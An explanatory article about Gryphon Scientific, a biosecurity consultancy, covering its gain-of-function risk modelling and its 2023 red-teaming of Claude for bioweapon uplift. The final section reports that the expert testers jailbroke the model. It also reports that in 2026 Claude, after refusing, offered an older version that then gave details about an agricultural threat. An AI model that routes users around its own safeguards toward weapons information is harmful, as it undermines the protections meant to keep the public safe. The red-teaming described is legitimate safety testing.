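# Gryphon Scientific: the biosecurity consultancy that tested frontier AI models

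## The firm, its government work and its sale to Deloitte

Gryphon Scientific was a research consultancy in Takoma Park, Maryland, that advised the US government on biological risk from 2005 to 2024. From February 2023 it also tested large language models for Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers to assess whether the models could help someone make a biological weapon.

The developers probably went to an outside firm because software engineers usually can't tell whether a model's answer to a question about a virus is right, or whether it would save an attacker any time. Gryphon employed scientists who had judged questions of that kind for government clients for most of two decades. Deloitte (2024), the consulting company that bought the business, placed Gryphon "at the forefront of AI safety" in its announcement of the purchase. Deloitte had an interest in praising the firm, but Gryphon's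 earlier projects support the claim as far as biology is concerned.

Much of that earlier work concerned biosafety, which means preventing accidental infection or release when people work with dangerous organisms. A technician who opens flu samples only inside a ventilated cabinet is practicing biosafety. Biosecurity means preventing the theft or deliberate misuse of organisms, materials and biological knowledge, for example by locking the freezer that holds the flu samples. The AI work added the terms red-teaming and uplift. Red-teaming is testing a system by acting as an adversary who tries to get harmful results from it, as when a virologist plays a terrorist and tries to persuade a chatbot to give advice it should refuse. Uplift is how much better someone does at a harmful task with an AI model than with other resources, usually the internet. If people with a search engine get four steps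 of a ten-step plan right, and similar people who also have a model get six, the uplift is two steps.

### Casagrande and the contract business

Gryphon's founder, Rocco Casagrande, took a degree in chemistry and biology at Cornell and a doctorate in experimental biology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to his biography on the lecture site VideoLectures. At Surface Logix, a Boston biotechnology firm, he led a team that built and tested detectors for biological agents. From December 2002 to March 2003, he was a United Nations biological weapons inspector in Iraq, where he took part in more than 50 inspections and ran the UN's biological analysis laboratory. His biography at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, also lists the laboratory post. Before Gryphon he headed the homeland security practice at Abt Associates, a large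 policy research firm, so he already knew how to sell analysis to federal agencies.

Government agencies paid Gryphon to answer questions that their own staff lacked the time or expertise to answer, and the firm delivered a report, a piece of software or a training course. Washington Technology's *Deloitte acquires public health research firm* used federal spending data to put Gryphon's unclassified prime contracts, which are those signed directly with the government, at about $5.5 million over the twelve months before the sale. Nearly all of that came from the departments of Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, and Defense. Gryphon's total income must have been higher, since the figure leaves out any classified work, any private clients and any federal money that reached the firm through another contractor.

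Single contracts could be large for a firm of this size. Defense Daily reported that Homeland Security had raised the ceiling on one of them by $2.9 million, to $6.7 million. The ceiling is the most the agency may spend, and actual spending can be well below it. The contract was to improve a tool that estimates the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism. Other jobs had little to do with weapons. Deloitte's page on the firm's past projects describes a literature review for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The team screened nearly 200,000 titles on COVID-19 and wrote up more than 2,600 of them to inform workplace safety. For the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the team built software that predicts how an outbreak will spread from country to country. For the State Department, it trained laboratory staff in Africa and Southeast Asia to protect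 high-containment laboratories from cyberattack.

A weakness of this kind of work is that the client may have a stake in the findings. The National Institutes of Health commissioned Gryphon's 2016 analysis of gain-of-function research (experiments that give an organism new or stronger traits), and it also funds much of the country's research on pathogens.

### How fast a technique reaches amateurs

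The project most like the later AI tests was a study of how quickly non-experts become able to use new laboratory techniques. In *The Accelerating Pace of the Democratization of Biotechnology* (*Nature Biotechnology*, 2019), Jackson, Sumner and colleagues traced the histories of 22 techniques, from protein purification (1937) to CRISPR gene editing (2012). Homeland Security paid for the study through Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor, so a count of Gryphon's prime contracts would miss federal work like this.

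For each technique, the researchers started from the year it was first demonstrated. They searched papers, company histories, government reports and course materials for dated milestones, such as the first repetition in another laboratory, the first kit on sale, the first company to offer the technique as a service and the first university laboratory class. At each milestone they rated the skill and money a user would need as very high, high, medium or low. Medium skill meant a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, and low skill meant no training beyond secondary-school biology. Low cost meant, roughly, that the user would not need an established laboratory.

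Next they fitted a curve for each milestone, relating the year of invention to the wait that followed. They chose an exponential curve, which has the form

ln T = a + bY

where T is the wait in years, Y is the year of invention, and a and b are the numbers that best fit the data. Because b came out negative for every milestone, the wait shrinks by a fixed percentage with each later year of invention. For the low-skill milestone the published forecasts imply a rate of about 2.6% a year, which would halve the wait roughly every 26 years.

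| Milestone | Techniques with a date | Median wait in the sample (years) | Forecast for a technique from 2020 | Forecast for a technique from 2030 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On sale as kit or equipment | 22 | 7 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.41 |
| Available as a paid service | 19 | 16 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.81 |
| University laboratory class | 21 | 12 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.68 |
| Low skill | 17 | 13 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 0.63 |
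| Low cost | 14 | 12 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 0.53 |

(R² is the share of the variation that the curve accounts for, with 1 as a perfect fit.)

The study's main finding is therefore that a technique from 2020 should come within reach of people with little skill or money in under 4.5 years, and one from 2030 in under 3.5. The histories of individual techniques show the same trend. Mammalian cell culture, which dates from 1948, took 40 years to reach the low-skill level. The polymerase chain reaction, the standard way of copying DNA, took six years from 1985, and CRISPR took four. The paid-service row is probably the most important for security, because it has the best fit and the steepest fall, and a customer who can pay a company to run a technique doesn't need to learn it.

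The skill and cost ratings were the researchers' own judgments, though the milestones that needed no such judgment show the same trend. Selection bias is a bigger problem. The sample contains only techniques in wide use today, so it leaves out failures and includes recent techniques only if they spread fast. Jackson and colleagues concede this but call it minor because the trend holds across the whole period. That seems a fair answer for the direction of the trend, but it is less convincing for the forecasts. Only three techniques in the sample date from after 2000, all of them gene-editing methods, and the researchers found no low-skill date for two of them. CRISPR, a famously quick success, is therefore the only recent data point on the low-skill curve. The researchers also point out a bias in the other direction, since they will have dated milestones too late rather than too early where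 evidence was hard to find.

The ratings are also limited because they apply to one technique at a time. Someone who can run a polymerase chain reaction from a kit is still far from able to complete a project that needs a dozen techniques in the right order and practical know-how that people seldom write down.

The published dispute over the study was about its use of the term "democratization", not its measurements. Beumer (2021), in *Democratizing biotechnology requires more than availability*, accepted the timelines as valuable but argued that scholars who study the democratization of technology use the term to mean that the public has a say in which technologies get developed and how. Beumer added that equating this with wide availability assumes the technology is desirable in the first place. Jackson and colleagues replied that they had meant only the dictionary sense, making something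 available to all people. Beumer's point about desirability is an odd objection to this study, since Homeland Security was not funding it out of enthusiasm for wider access.

### Laboratories that no federal agency oversees

Oversight matters more if more people can do this work. In the United States, it depends on which pathogen a laboratory studies and who pays for the research, and private laboratories can fall outside the rules on both counts. In *Testimony Before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce*, Casagrande (2023) described a hypothetical privately funded group that sets up a makeshift laboratory and tries to make an influenza virus deadlier or easier to catch. If the strain is not on the federal list of select agents (the most tightly controlled pathogens and toxins) and the purpose is peaceful, no federal body can check that the group works safely, or stop it if it doesn't.

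Gryphon Scientific's *Characterizing Private-Sector Research on Human Pathogens in the United States*, published in July 2023, examined how much of this research the private sector does. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, funded the work. The team combined several sources of data because private laboratories answer to fewer overseers than government or academic ones. According to Deloitte's summary, the team estimated that about one quarter of human pathogen research in the country takes place in the private sector, counting nonprofit organizations as well as companies. This research is done under lighter rules, but the estimate does not show how much of it is dangerous, and plenty of research on human pathogens involves organisms that pose little risk to anyone outside the laboratory.

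In his testimony on April 27, 2023, Casagrande asked for a single biosafety system covering all dangerous pathogens, whoever funds or employs the researchers, and for one federal agency, new or existing, to run it. No agency had that job at the time. His colleagues had made the case a year earlier in *A Call for a National Agency for Biorisk Management*. According to the summary in *The Gryphon Scientific Biosecurity Collection*, the Pandora Report's online archive at George Mason University, they argued that federal, state and local rules form a patchwork with major gaps and that infectious diseases cross state lines.

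In the more original part of his testimony, Casagrande told the committee that aviation and nuclear power have a long tradition of research into accidents, while biosafety has almost none because hardly anyone has paid for it. Laboratories therefore don't know how most accidents happen or which precautions prevent them. They keep adding new precautions to the old ones, and he said some of these are "simply theater". Research could save money by showing which ones to drop. He also wanted standards for how many safety staff a research institution needs, fellowships to replace an aging and burned-out workforce, and permission to charge safety costs directly to research grants. Most institutions pay their biosafety staff out of general overhead, which makes the safety office look like a drain on everyone else's budget.

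He estimated that the research, the standards and the workforce programs would cost $60 million a year, about 1% of the budget of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the main federal funder in the field. In 2019 he had asked for $10 million a year for the research alone. Closing the gaps in oversight would cost more. He gave no figure for that, but said that spending on the scale of one major weapons program would transform American biosafety.

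Casagrande used other countries as examples to answer the objection that more oversight would stifle research. Canada, Switzerland, Germany and the United Kingdom all supervise their pathogen laboratories comprehensively and still have strong research communities. Switzerland and Canada have more laboratories per head that can handle the most dangerous pathogens than the United States does. The comparison shows that strict rules and active research can coexist, but the testimony doesn't estimate how much of researchers' time a new American agency would take up. Casagrande was also arguing for public money in a field where his own firm worked, though that doesn't make him wrong about the shortage of data. Open Philanthropy's *Gryphon Scientific — Empirical Biosafety Research* records a $2 million grant to Gryphon for just this kind of study.

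### The sale

Deloitte announced on April 29, 2024 that it had acquired "substantially all of the assets" of Gryphon Scientific, and that Gryphon's scientists, programmers and policy specialists would join Deloitte. The companies did not disclose the price. Washington Technology reported that Gryphon was already a founding member of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran.

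A good part of the announcement was about AI, but only a small part concerned testing models for dangerous knowledge. Deloitte said the combined team would develop practical uses of AI in health, and identify and manage risks to make AI systems trustworthy, through a unit called the Federal Health AI Accelerator. The executives quoted in the announcement spoke mainly about federal clients, public health and data analytics. Casagrande, by then Gryphon's executive chairman, said the firm would continue its mission inside Deloitte.

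Casagrande moved to Deloitte with his staff. *Characterizing the Private Sector in US Human Pathogen Research*, the journal version of the private-laboratory study, lists him as a managing director at Deloitte Consulting in Rosslyn, Virginia, and his co-authors, Greene and Cerles, as senior consultants there.

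## The 2016 risk model of gain-of-function research

In 2016, Gryphon finished a study for the National Institutes of Health (NIH) of the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research on influenza and coronaviruses. The team had to estimate how likely a laboratory accident is to start a pandemic, but had hardly any data on how often laboratory workers infect themselves.

### The funding pause and the commission

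In 2011 and 2012, scientists and officials argued over two papers in which researchers had altered a bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between mammals. The argument returned in 2014 after safety lapses at federal laboratories, though none of the lapses involved gain-of-function experiments. In October 2014, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. Coronaviruses cause SARS and MERS, which are severe respiratory diseases. The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), its advisory panel on such research, to recommend a policy that could replace the pause.

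NIH hired Gryphon to inform the board. *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*, an article from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service, reports that NIH awarded the $1.1 million contract in March 2015. Gryphon worked for eight months and produced a 1,001-page draft dated December 8. The board that later judged the study had also helped to shape it. It approved a framework for the study in May, and the timeline in NIH's *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies* shows that its working group received updates from July to November.

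### From a spill to a pandemic

In a summary for the board, Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, presented the accident model as a product:

risk = P(infection) × P(escape) × consequences

P(infection) is the chance that an accident infects someone outside containment. P(escape) is the chance that the outbreak then gets past local control. The consequences are the illnesses and deaths that follow.

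The team estimated P(infection) with fault trees, a technique from nuclear safety. The study's chapter bibliographies, hosted by the Pandora Report as Gryphon Scientific's *Risk & Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research* (2024), include the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1981 handbook on the method. An analyst starts from a bad outcome, such as an infected worker, and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In an invented example, a worker spills a sample in one session out of 1,000 and wears a faulty respirator in one out of 100. If the two failures are independent, they coincide in one session out of 100,000. Adding up the probabilities of all such paths gives the total chance of an infection.

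Gryphon interviewed researchers about how often they ran each kind of experiment and what precautions they took. It then ran the model many times with inputs drawn from a range of plausible values (Monte Carlo simulation). Relative to seasonal flu, set at 1, the chance of a laboratory-acquired infection was 0.10 for pandemic flu strains, 0.03 for the SARS virus and 0.01 for the MERS virus. Gryphon assumed that laboratories handle seasonal flu at biosafety level 2 of four and the other viruses at level 3, where workers have extra respiratory protection.

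For P(escape), the team used a branching-process model, which follows an outbreak from one infected person to the next. Each person infects a random number of others, so an outbreak can die out by chance even if the average is above one new infection per person. Chance matters most when a few people infect many others and most infect nobody. SARS and MERS spread that way, so most single infections in the community lead to no further cases. The model also accounted for public health measures.

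Gryphon used epidemic models to estimate how many people would fall ill and die in outbreaks that escape. These models divide a population into people who are susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered, and move them between groups as the disease spreads.

Lynn Klotz, a senior science fellow at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, cites the report's figures for seasonal flu in a critique, *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report* (2015). Gryphon estimated that about 2% of laboratory infections lead to a local outbreak and about 20% of local outbreaks lead to a pandemic. The chance that one infection leads to a pandemic is therefore 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004, or 0.4%.

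### Why the study compared strains

Gryphon mostly avoided saying how dangerous any experiment is in absolute terms. It estimated how much more dangerous a modified virus is than its natural counterpart. If the same people handle both viruses in the same laboratory, they should have about the same number of accidents with each, and P(infection) cancels:

risk (modified) ÷ risk (natural) = [P(escape) × consequences] for the modified strain ÷ [P(escape) × consequences] for the natural strain

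The cancellation removes the number the team knew least about. It holds for nearly all the traits studied, because the fault trees predicted that only one of them would significantly raise the chance of a laboratory infection.

In a second set of slides, also titled *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, Casagrande (2016) worked through an example for a National Academies symposium in March 2016. A seasonal flu strain that people's existing immunity no longer recognizes is two to three times as likely to escape local control and could cause ten times as many deaths, so its risk is 20 to 30 times that of the natural strain. Casagrande then asked what a funder should do with such a figure. A hundredfold increase from a very low level may be harmless, and a colleague down the hall may be working on a natural virus that poses more risk than the modified one. He thought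 much of the quarrel over gain-of-function research arose because nobody had agreed on how much risk is acceptable with natural viruses.

The answer also depends on which natural strain is used for comparison. The draft's summaries used the 1918 pandemic flu as the benchmark, and few modifications look alarming beside it. The only combination of traits that exceeded every known natural strain was a flu virus that was as contagious as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of the people it infected. Casagrande argued that the 1918 virus was a reasonable measure of the "maximum allowable risk" because the government still allowed work on the natural virus. But by March the team had accounted for the immunity people gained from the 2009 flu pandemic, and the 1918 virus was no longer the riskiest natural strain. Because the ranking changed within three months of the draft, it is a shaky basis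 for a funding rule.

### Security and benefits

The accident model was one of four parts of Gryphon Scientific's *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2016). The others covered deliberate acts against a laboratory, misuse of published information, and the benefits of the research.

The team concluded that security against deliberate acts deserves as much attention as safety. Laboratories monitor their workers' health and can isolate someone who falls ill after an accident. If a thief or saboteur secretly infects a member of the public, nobody is monitoring that person, so a local outbreak is much more likely. Gryphon estimated that one such event every 50 to 200 years would match the total risk from accidents, and judged that comparable events had happened often enough to take this seriously. The estimate depends on the assumed rate of accidental infections.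 If accidents are rarer than Gryphon assumed, security breaches could also be less frequent and still match the risk from accidents.

In the information assessment, the team examined whether future papers would give malicious people anything new. It concluded that influenza papers would add little, because researchers had already published the relevant methods. It saw significant remaining risk from coronavirus papers, although a lack of suitable laboratory models limited that research.

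To assess benefits, the team collected the published arguments for and against the research, contacted every author who had made one, and interviewed vaccine and drug developers. Some work had benefits that no alternative could provide, most clearly research that helps manufacturers produce seasonal flu vaccine. The team did not quantify the benefits, however, so nobody could compare them numerically with the risks.

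### One pandemic in about 1,700 years

In section 6.8 of the report, Gryphon did attempt an absolute estimate. Klotz quotes much of it. The team considered about 100 laboratories, most of them working on seasonal flu, over 20 years, and knew of no laboratory-acquired infection in any of them. It then supposed that three infections had gone unnoticed or unreported:

3 infections ÷ (100 laboratories × 20 years) = 0.0015 infections per laboratory-year

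0.0015 × 100 laboratories = 0.15 infections per year

0.15 × 0.004 = 0.0006 pandemics per year, or one in about 1,700 years

Gryphon gave a range of 750 to 5,000 years. With three infections, 750 years corresponds to a roughly 0.9% chance that an infection leads to a pandemic, and 5,000 years to a roughly 0.13% chance.

The central estimate depends just as much on the number of infections. It becomes 5,000 years with one unnoticed infection instead of three, and 500 years with ten. Gryphon called its basis for the infection rate "a weak estimate".

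### Klotz's 16 deaths per laboratory-year

Klotz objected to expressing risk as the time between pandemics, because a long interval sounds safe no matter how many people a pandemic would kill. The commentary converts Gryphon's figures into expected deaths for bird flu viruses that researchers have altered to spread through the air between mammals.

| Input | Value | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory-year with seasonal flu | 0.0015 | Gryphon's, from the three assumed infections |
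| Adjustment for a stricter laboratory | × 0.03 | Gryphon's for the SARS virus; Klotz applied it to altered bird flu |
| Chance that an infection leads to a pandemic | × 0.004 | Gryphon's for seasonal flu; Klotz applied it to altered bird flu |
| World population | × 7.3 billion | Klotz's |
| Share of people infected | × 25% | Klotz's |
| Share of infected people who die | × 5% | Klotz's |
| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | about 16.4 | Klotz's result |

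The first three rows give a chance of 1.8 in 10 million that one laboratory starts a pandemic in a given year. The next three give about 91 million deaths if it does. Klotz assumed ten laboratories working for ten years, which raises the total to 1,640 expected deaths. Klotz argued that no ethics board would approve a study of human volunteers with an expected 16.4 deaths a year.

The 16 deaths a year are a long-run average. On these figures, a laboratory would run for about 5.6 million years, on average, between pandemics that each killed 91 million people. Averaging is a standard way to compare such risks, but the result depends on its inputs, and the fatality rate is the least certain of those Klotz supplied. The 5% rate is between the World Health Organization's 60% for natural bird flu in people and other researchers' estimate of a small fraction of 1%. At 60% the expected toll would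 be nearly 200 deaths per laboratory-year, and at 0.5% it would be under two.

Not all of the inputs Klotz borrowed were pessimistic. Gryphon's ratio for pandemic flu strains at biosafety level 3 was 0.10, and an altered bird flu is arguably more like those strains than like SARS. Using that ratio raises the toll to about 55.

Klotz also suggested that the true figure could be 50 times higher, or about 820 deaths, arguing that a single infected researcher can seed a pandemic directly, so the model doesn't need a separate step for a local outbreak. This is less persuasive, because Gryphon's 2% probability for that step seems to reflect the monitoring and isolation of laboratory workers, and dropping it means assuming that those precautions never work.

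The comparison with an ethics board is fair in one respect, since people who died in a pandemic would not have volunteered. But ethics boards also weigh a study's potential benefits, and the 16.4 deaths are not weighed against any. Gryphon did not quantify the benefits, so its assessment could not have provided a figure to compare with the deaths.

### Klotz's objections and Gryphon's data gaps

Klotz's main complaint was that Gryphon had guessed the infection rate. In the commentary, Klotz found it hard to believe that 100 laboratories had no infections in 20 years. Many flu infections cause no symptoms, a sick worker would probably blame the flu going around town, and reporting a doubtful case means paperwork. Klotz therefore considered even three infections a low guess.

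Gryphon largely agreed about the gap. Casagrande told the National Academies symposium that most laboratory accidents begin with human error, but that the team had found very little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes, apart from some on animal bites. The team had borrowed error rates from other industries, which he said ruled out a rigorous estimate of absolute risk. He called for research on human error in laboratories, and did so again in his 2023 testimony to Congress.

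A second objection was that the accident chapter doesn't give sources for its numbers. Klotz had less than a month to comment and read only that chapter closely. Gryphon compiled bibliographies, but a list of sources for a whole chapter doesn't show which ones support a particular figure in a table. In the May 2016 draft of *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research*, the NSABB's working group found the study exhaustively documented, but not always clear about how reliable the information from interviews was.

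Klotz's best point is that the report left out a 2013 compilation by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention of accidents with the most tightly controlled pathogens, as well as the agency's own well-publicized accidents. Gryphon had argued that a worker overfills a tube just as often whichever pathogen is in it. If so, the team had a reason to apply records from other pathogens to influenza.

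Klotz also thought Gryphon underestimated the risk from coronaviruses. The team had concluded that natural SARS and MERS viruses had a minimal chance of causing a pandemic, because they spread too poorly and public health measures work well against them. Klotz replied that such measures might fail in poor or war-torn countries, as they had with Ebola. A different coronavirus caused the COVID-19 pandemic, so it doesn't settle whether Gryphon was right about the SARS and MERS viruses then known.

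### What the advisory board recommended

On May 24, 2016, the board voted unanimously to send its recommendations to the government. It concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies, which it called "gain-of-function research of concern", needed extra oversight. These are studies that researchers can reasonably expect to produce a pathogen that is both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. The board wanted experts from several disciplines to review such proposals against eight principles before the government funds them. One principle was that no safer method could answer the same question. The board also recommended oversight of this research regardless of who funds it.

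The board considered drawing up a list of banned experiments but decided against it. It held that some studies should not go ahead because their benefits don't justify their risks, but wanted reviewers to decide case by case.

Gryphon's study influenced the board mainly by helping it tell worrying experiments from routine ones. The two traits in the board's definition match the combination that Gryphon had found riskiest. The working group called the study "comprehensive, objective, reasonable", but warned that a fivefold or tenfold increase may mean little if the starting risk is tiny, and that a twofold difference could be noise. The group set no numerical threshold, and for ethics and policy it drew on other work, including a separate ethical analysis that NIH had commissioned. On one point, it read the study more optimistically than Casagrande had presented it, describing the information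 risk as small for SARS and MERS as well as influenza.

Three Gryphon scientists spoke at the meeting as members of the public. According to NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016), Casagrande said the draft did not fit well with the study's findings on viruses that evade immunity. Ryan Ritterson asked that any collection of accident data include near misses, and the board added them. Corey Meyer pointed out that the definition could cover trivial changes to viruses that were already dangerous, and the board clarified that it meant pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential.

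### US policy since 2016

A federal framework for reviewing this research followed in 2017, and a broader policy in 2024. The 2024 policy was due to start on May 6, 2025, but never took effect. On May 5, the White House issued an executive order calling for a replacement within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In September, the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported that the administration had missed the deadline.

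The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated July 20, 2026. It goes further than the advisory board did by banning federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The ban covers research that seeks, or has a substantial risk of achieving, any of seven outcomes, if the result could do significant harm to society. One of the seven is weakening the protection that immunity gives, so federal policy now explicitly covers the issue Casagrande raised in 2016. Agencies may still fund research with some potential for these outcomes, but only after a single independent body has checked that it falls outside the ban. The policy gave agencies 90 days to set up that body and 120 days to issue guidance, and gave research institutions 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to set up their own review panels. An existing suspension of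 such research stays in force until the guidance and the review process are in place.

SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) noted that even some scientists who favor tighter rules feared that the vague wording would cause confusion. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research. The policy also lacks the benchmark that Casagrande wanted. Reviewers must ask whether experts would expect a dangerous outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", a term the policy does not define numerically.

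Private research remains mostly outside the rules. Institutions that receive federal life sciences money must report privately funded work of this kind, but those that receive none are only encouraged to adopt similar oversight. An interagency group is to consider further measures, and a complete ban would need new legislation.

The shortage of accident data may ease somewhat. In August 2026, NIH proposed a biosafety policy that would extend its current rules, which cover genetically modified material, to all research with biological hazards at the institutions it supports. The policy would require institutions to report every confirmed or potential laboratory-acquired infection, and every incident at biosafety levels 3 and 4 (NIH 2026, table of changes). The comment period closed on October 19. These reports would replace guesses, such as Gryphon's figure of three infections, with a count,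 although calculating a rate would also require data on how much work the laboratories do.

The July policy exempts purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on a federal list of concern. The policy does apply to anyone seeking federal money to make such an agent in a laboratory. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor developments that combine AI and biology (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026).

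## Expert red-teaming of Claude in 2023

In its 2016 study, Gryphon had examined whether future research papers would teach malicious readers anything new. Early in 2023, Anthropic asked the firm a similar question about Claude, Anthropic's large language model: could it supply the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon? Casagrande (2023) described the work to a Senate forum on AI that December in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*.

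### Several dozen questions, ten times each

Gryphon assigned staff with advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and long experience in biosecurity. They wrote several dozen questions about the knowledge gaps that matter most to an attacker, covering every stage from choosing an organism to carrying out the attack. Casagrande called the set of questions a rubric, though that word usually means a fixed guide for scoring answers.

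Language models generate text partly at random, so the same question can get a correct answer on one try and an invented one on the next. The team therefore asked each question at least ten times. The models often made mistakes, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time, and some critical questions nearly always.

"At least some of the time" is a low bar. If a model is right with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, then

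chance of at least one right answer in ten tries = 1 − (1 − p)^10

If each answer has only a 20% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of ten is right is about 89%. A virologist who can recognize the right answer loses little by asking again. A beginner doesn't know which of the ten to believe, and errors add up over a long project. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 11%. Anthropic's account of the project, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), includes the same point without the arithmetic, noting that causing harm often takes many accurate pieces of information, so a single alarming answer proves little.

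Casagrande thought the models could help both experts and beginners. Experienced scientists could get advice on turning an organism into a weapon and planning its use, which their training doesn't cover. People with less training could get help with choosing and obtaining a pathogen, getting around the controls on access to it, and working out why an experiment had failed. One of his staff, who had done postdoctoral work in a laboratory that studies a virus capable of causing a pandemic, judged the models' advice on common problems with that virus to be at postdoctoral level.

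### The comparison with earlier models

With the developers' help, the team also tested versions of the models that simulated what had been available several months or a year before. This time it asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times. Ten tries can reveal a dangerous answer but are too few to measure a change in accuracy. The standard error of a measured success rate, which is roughly how far it tends to fall from the true rate, is

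√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where n is the number of tries. For a model that is right half the time, this comes to about 16 percentage points with ten tries and half a point with 10,000. A large number of tries also picks up rare successes. If a model is right once in 1,000 tries, a test of ten will miss it 99% of the time, while a test of 10,000 should find about ten correct answers.

The earlier versions did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that the errors of 2023 would be less common in the next generation of models, which he expected as soon as 2024. He thought Gryphon had done its study at an unusual moment. The team would probably have called the risk low a year earlier, when models did not understand scientific concepts, and models that could truly help an attacker might already have been on sale a year later.

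The comparison is good evidence that the models were improving, but Casagrande gave no scores, so outsiders can't tell how fast. He also didn't explain how the developers simulated the older models. Better answers to separate questions don't guarantee that a user could combine them into a working plan.

### Two public accounts

Anthropic had published its account on July 26, 2023, more than four months before Casagrande's statement. In it, Anthropic credited "top biosecurity experts" without naming Gryphon. Casagrande linked Gryphon to the work, and Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) identified it as the firm that Anthropic had hired.

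| | Anthropic, July 2023 | Casagrande, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Anthropic's own | Frontier models, with no separate results for Claude |
| Work described | More than 150 hours with experts over six months | Several dozen questions, each asked at least ten times |
| Quality of answers | Sometimes expert-level; infrequent in most areas, frequent in others | Almost every question right at least sometimes, some critical ones nearly always |
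| Help to an attacker | "likely small today" but growing relatively fast | Not something red-teaming alone can determine |
| Outlook | Serious risk possible in two to three years | Models that could truly aid misuse possible in 2024 |

The accounts differ more in tone than in substance, since a model that is right one time in five could be described as giving expert answers either infrequently or "at least sometimes". The forecasts differ more. Anthropic's decisions came closer to its slower forecast, since it introduced security measures for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*.

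The experts worked through a private interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools that protected the public version of Claude. They also learned to jailbreak the model, which means wording requests so that it gives answers it should withhold. Their results therefore describe what a determined expert could get from Claude with some of its protections removed, which is more than an ordinary customer would have got.

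Neither account includes the questions, the answers, the scores for each topic or the version of Claude. Anthropic called the details highly sensitive and declined to tell Semafor more. The secrecy is reasonable because a list of the questions that models answer best would be an information hazard, meaning true information that could cause harm if it spread. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the specialists agreed with one another, or whether a quick search would have turned up the same facts. By contrast, Klotz could rework the 2016 risk estimate because Gryphon had published its figures. Both organizations also had a stake in how people saw the results, since Anthropic sells Claude and was asking for regulation, and Gryphon sold this kind of testing.

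Expert probing can show that a model has a piece of dangerous knowledge and how reliably it produces it, but showing that the model helps an attacker more than a search engine or a library would requires a comparison with people who use those instead. Casagrande acknowledged this and called the lack of large comparisons "a major shortcoming of our work so far". RAND, a policy research organization, had by then run a small first experiment with Gryphon. In July, Anthropic made the stronger claim that models without safeguards could speed up an attacker's work compared with the internet alone, and make some tasks possible that otherwise were not. The same post listed the comparison with a search engine among the experiments Anthropic still wanted to run, so the claim rested on expert judgment rather than measurement.

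### Filters, testimony and a longer list of misuses

Anthropic changed Claude's training so that the model could better distinguish harmful uses of biology from harmless ones. It did this partly with constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles. The company also added classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous material, to make it harder for a user to collect and combine many expert-level answers. It reported that the training changes "meaningfully reduce harmful outputs" but gave no figures.

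Journalists tested a similar fix three years later. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, said that Anthropic had adjusted Claude's filters to make it refuse to discuss a particular threat to agriculture. The New York Times reported in *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, published in April 2026, that Claude refused its reporters' questions about the microbe but offered to continue with an older version, which then went into detail. Anthropic said it offered older models on purpose because they were less likely to provide harmful information.

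On July 25, 2023, the day before the post appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the findings to a Senate subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) said that some steps toward a biological weapon require knowledge that "cannot be found on Google or in textbooks", and that current models could fill in some of those steps, "incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that models without safeguards would fill in all of them within two to three years if progress continued at the same pace. He also said that Anthropic had briefed government officials, who found the results disquieting, and was piloting a way for AI companies to share such risks and fixes with one another.

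Amodei asked Congress to protect chips and trained models from theft, to require safety tests before companies release new models, and to fund research on how to test them. He accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially. According to the hearing record published by Hendrix (2023) in *Transcript*, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the session, restated Amodei's forecast with a shorter timeline, saying the most severe biological dangers were two years away, or possibly less.

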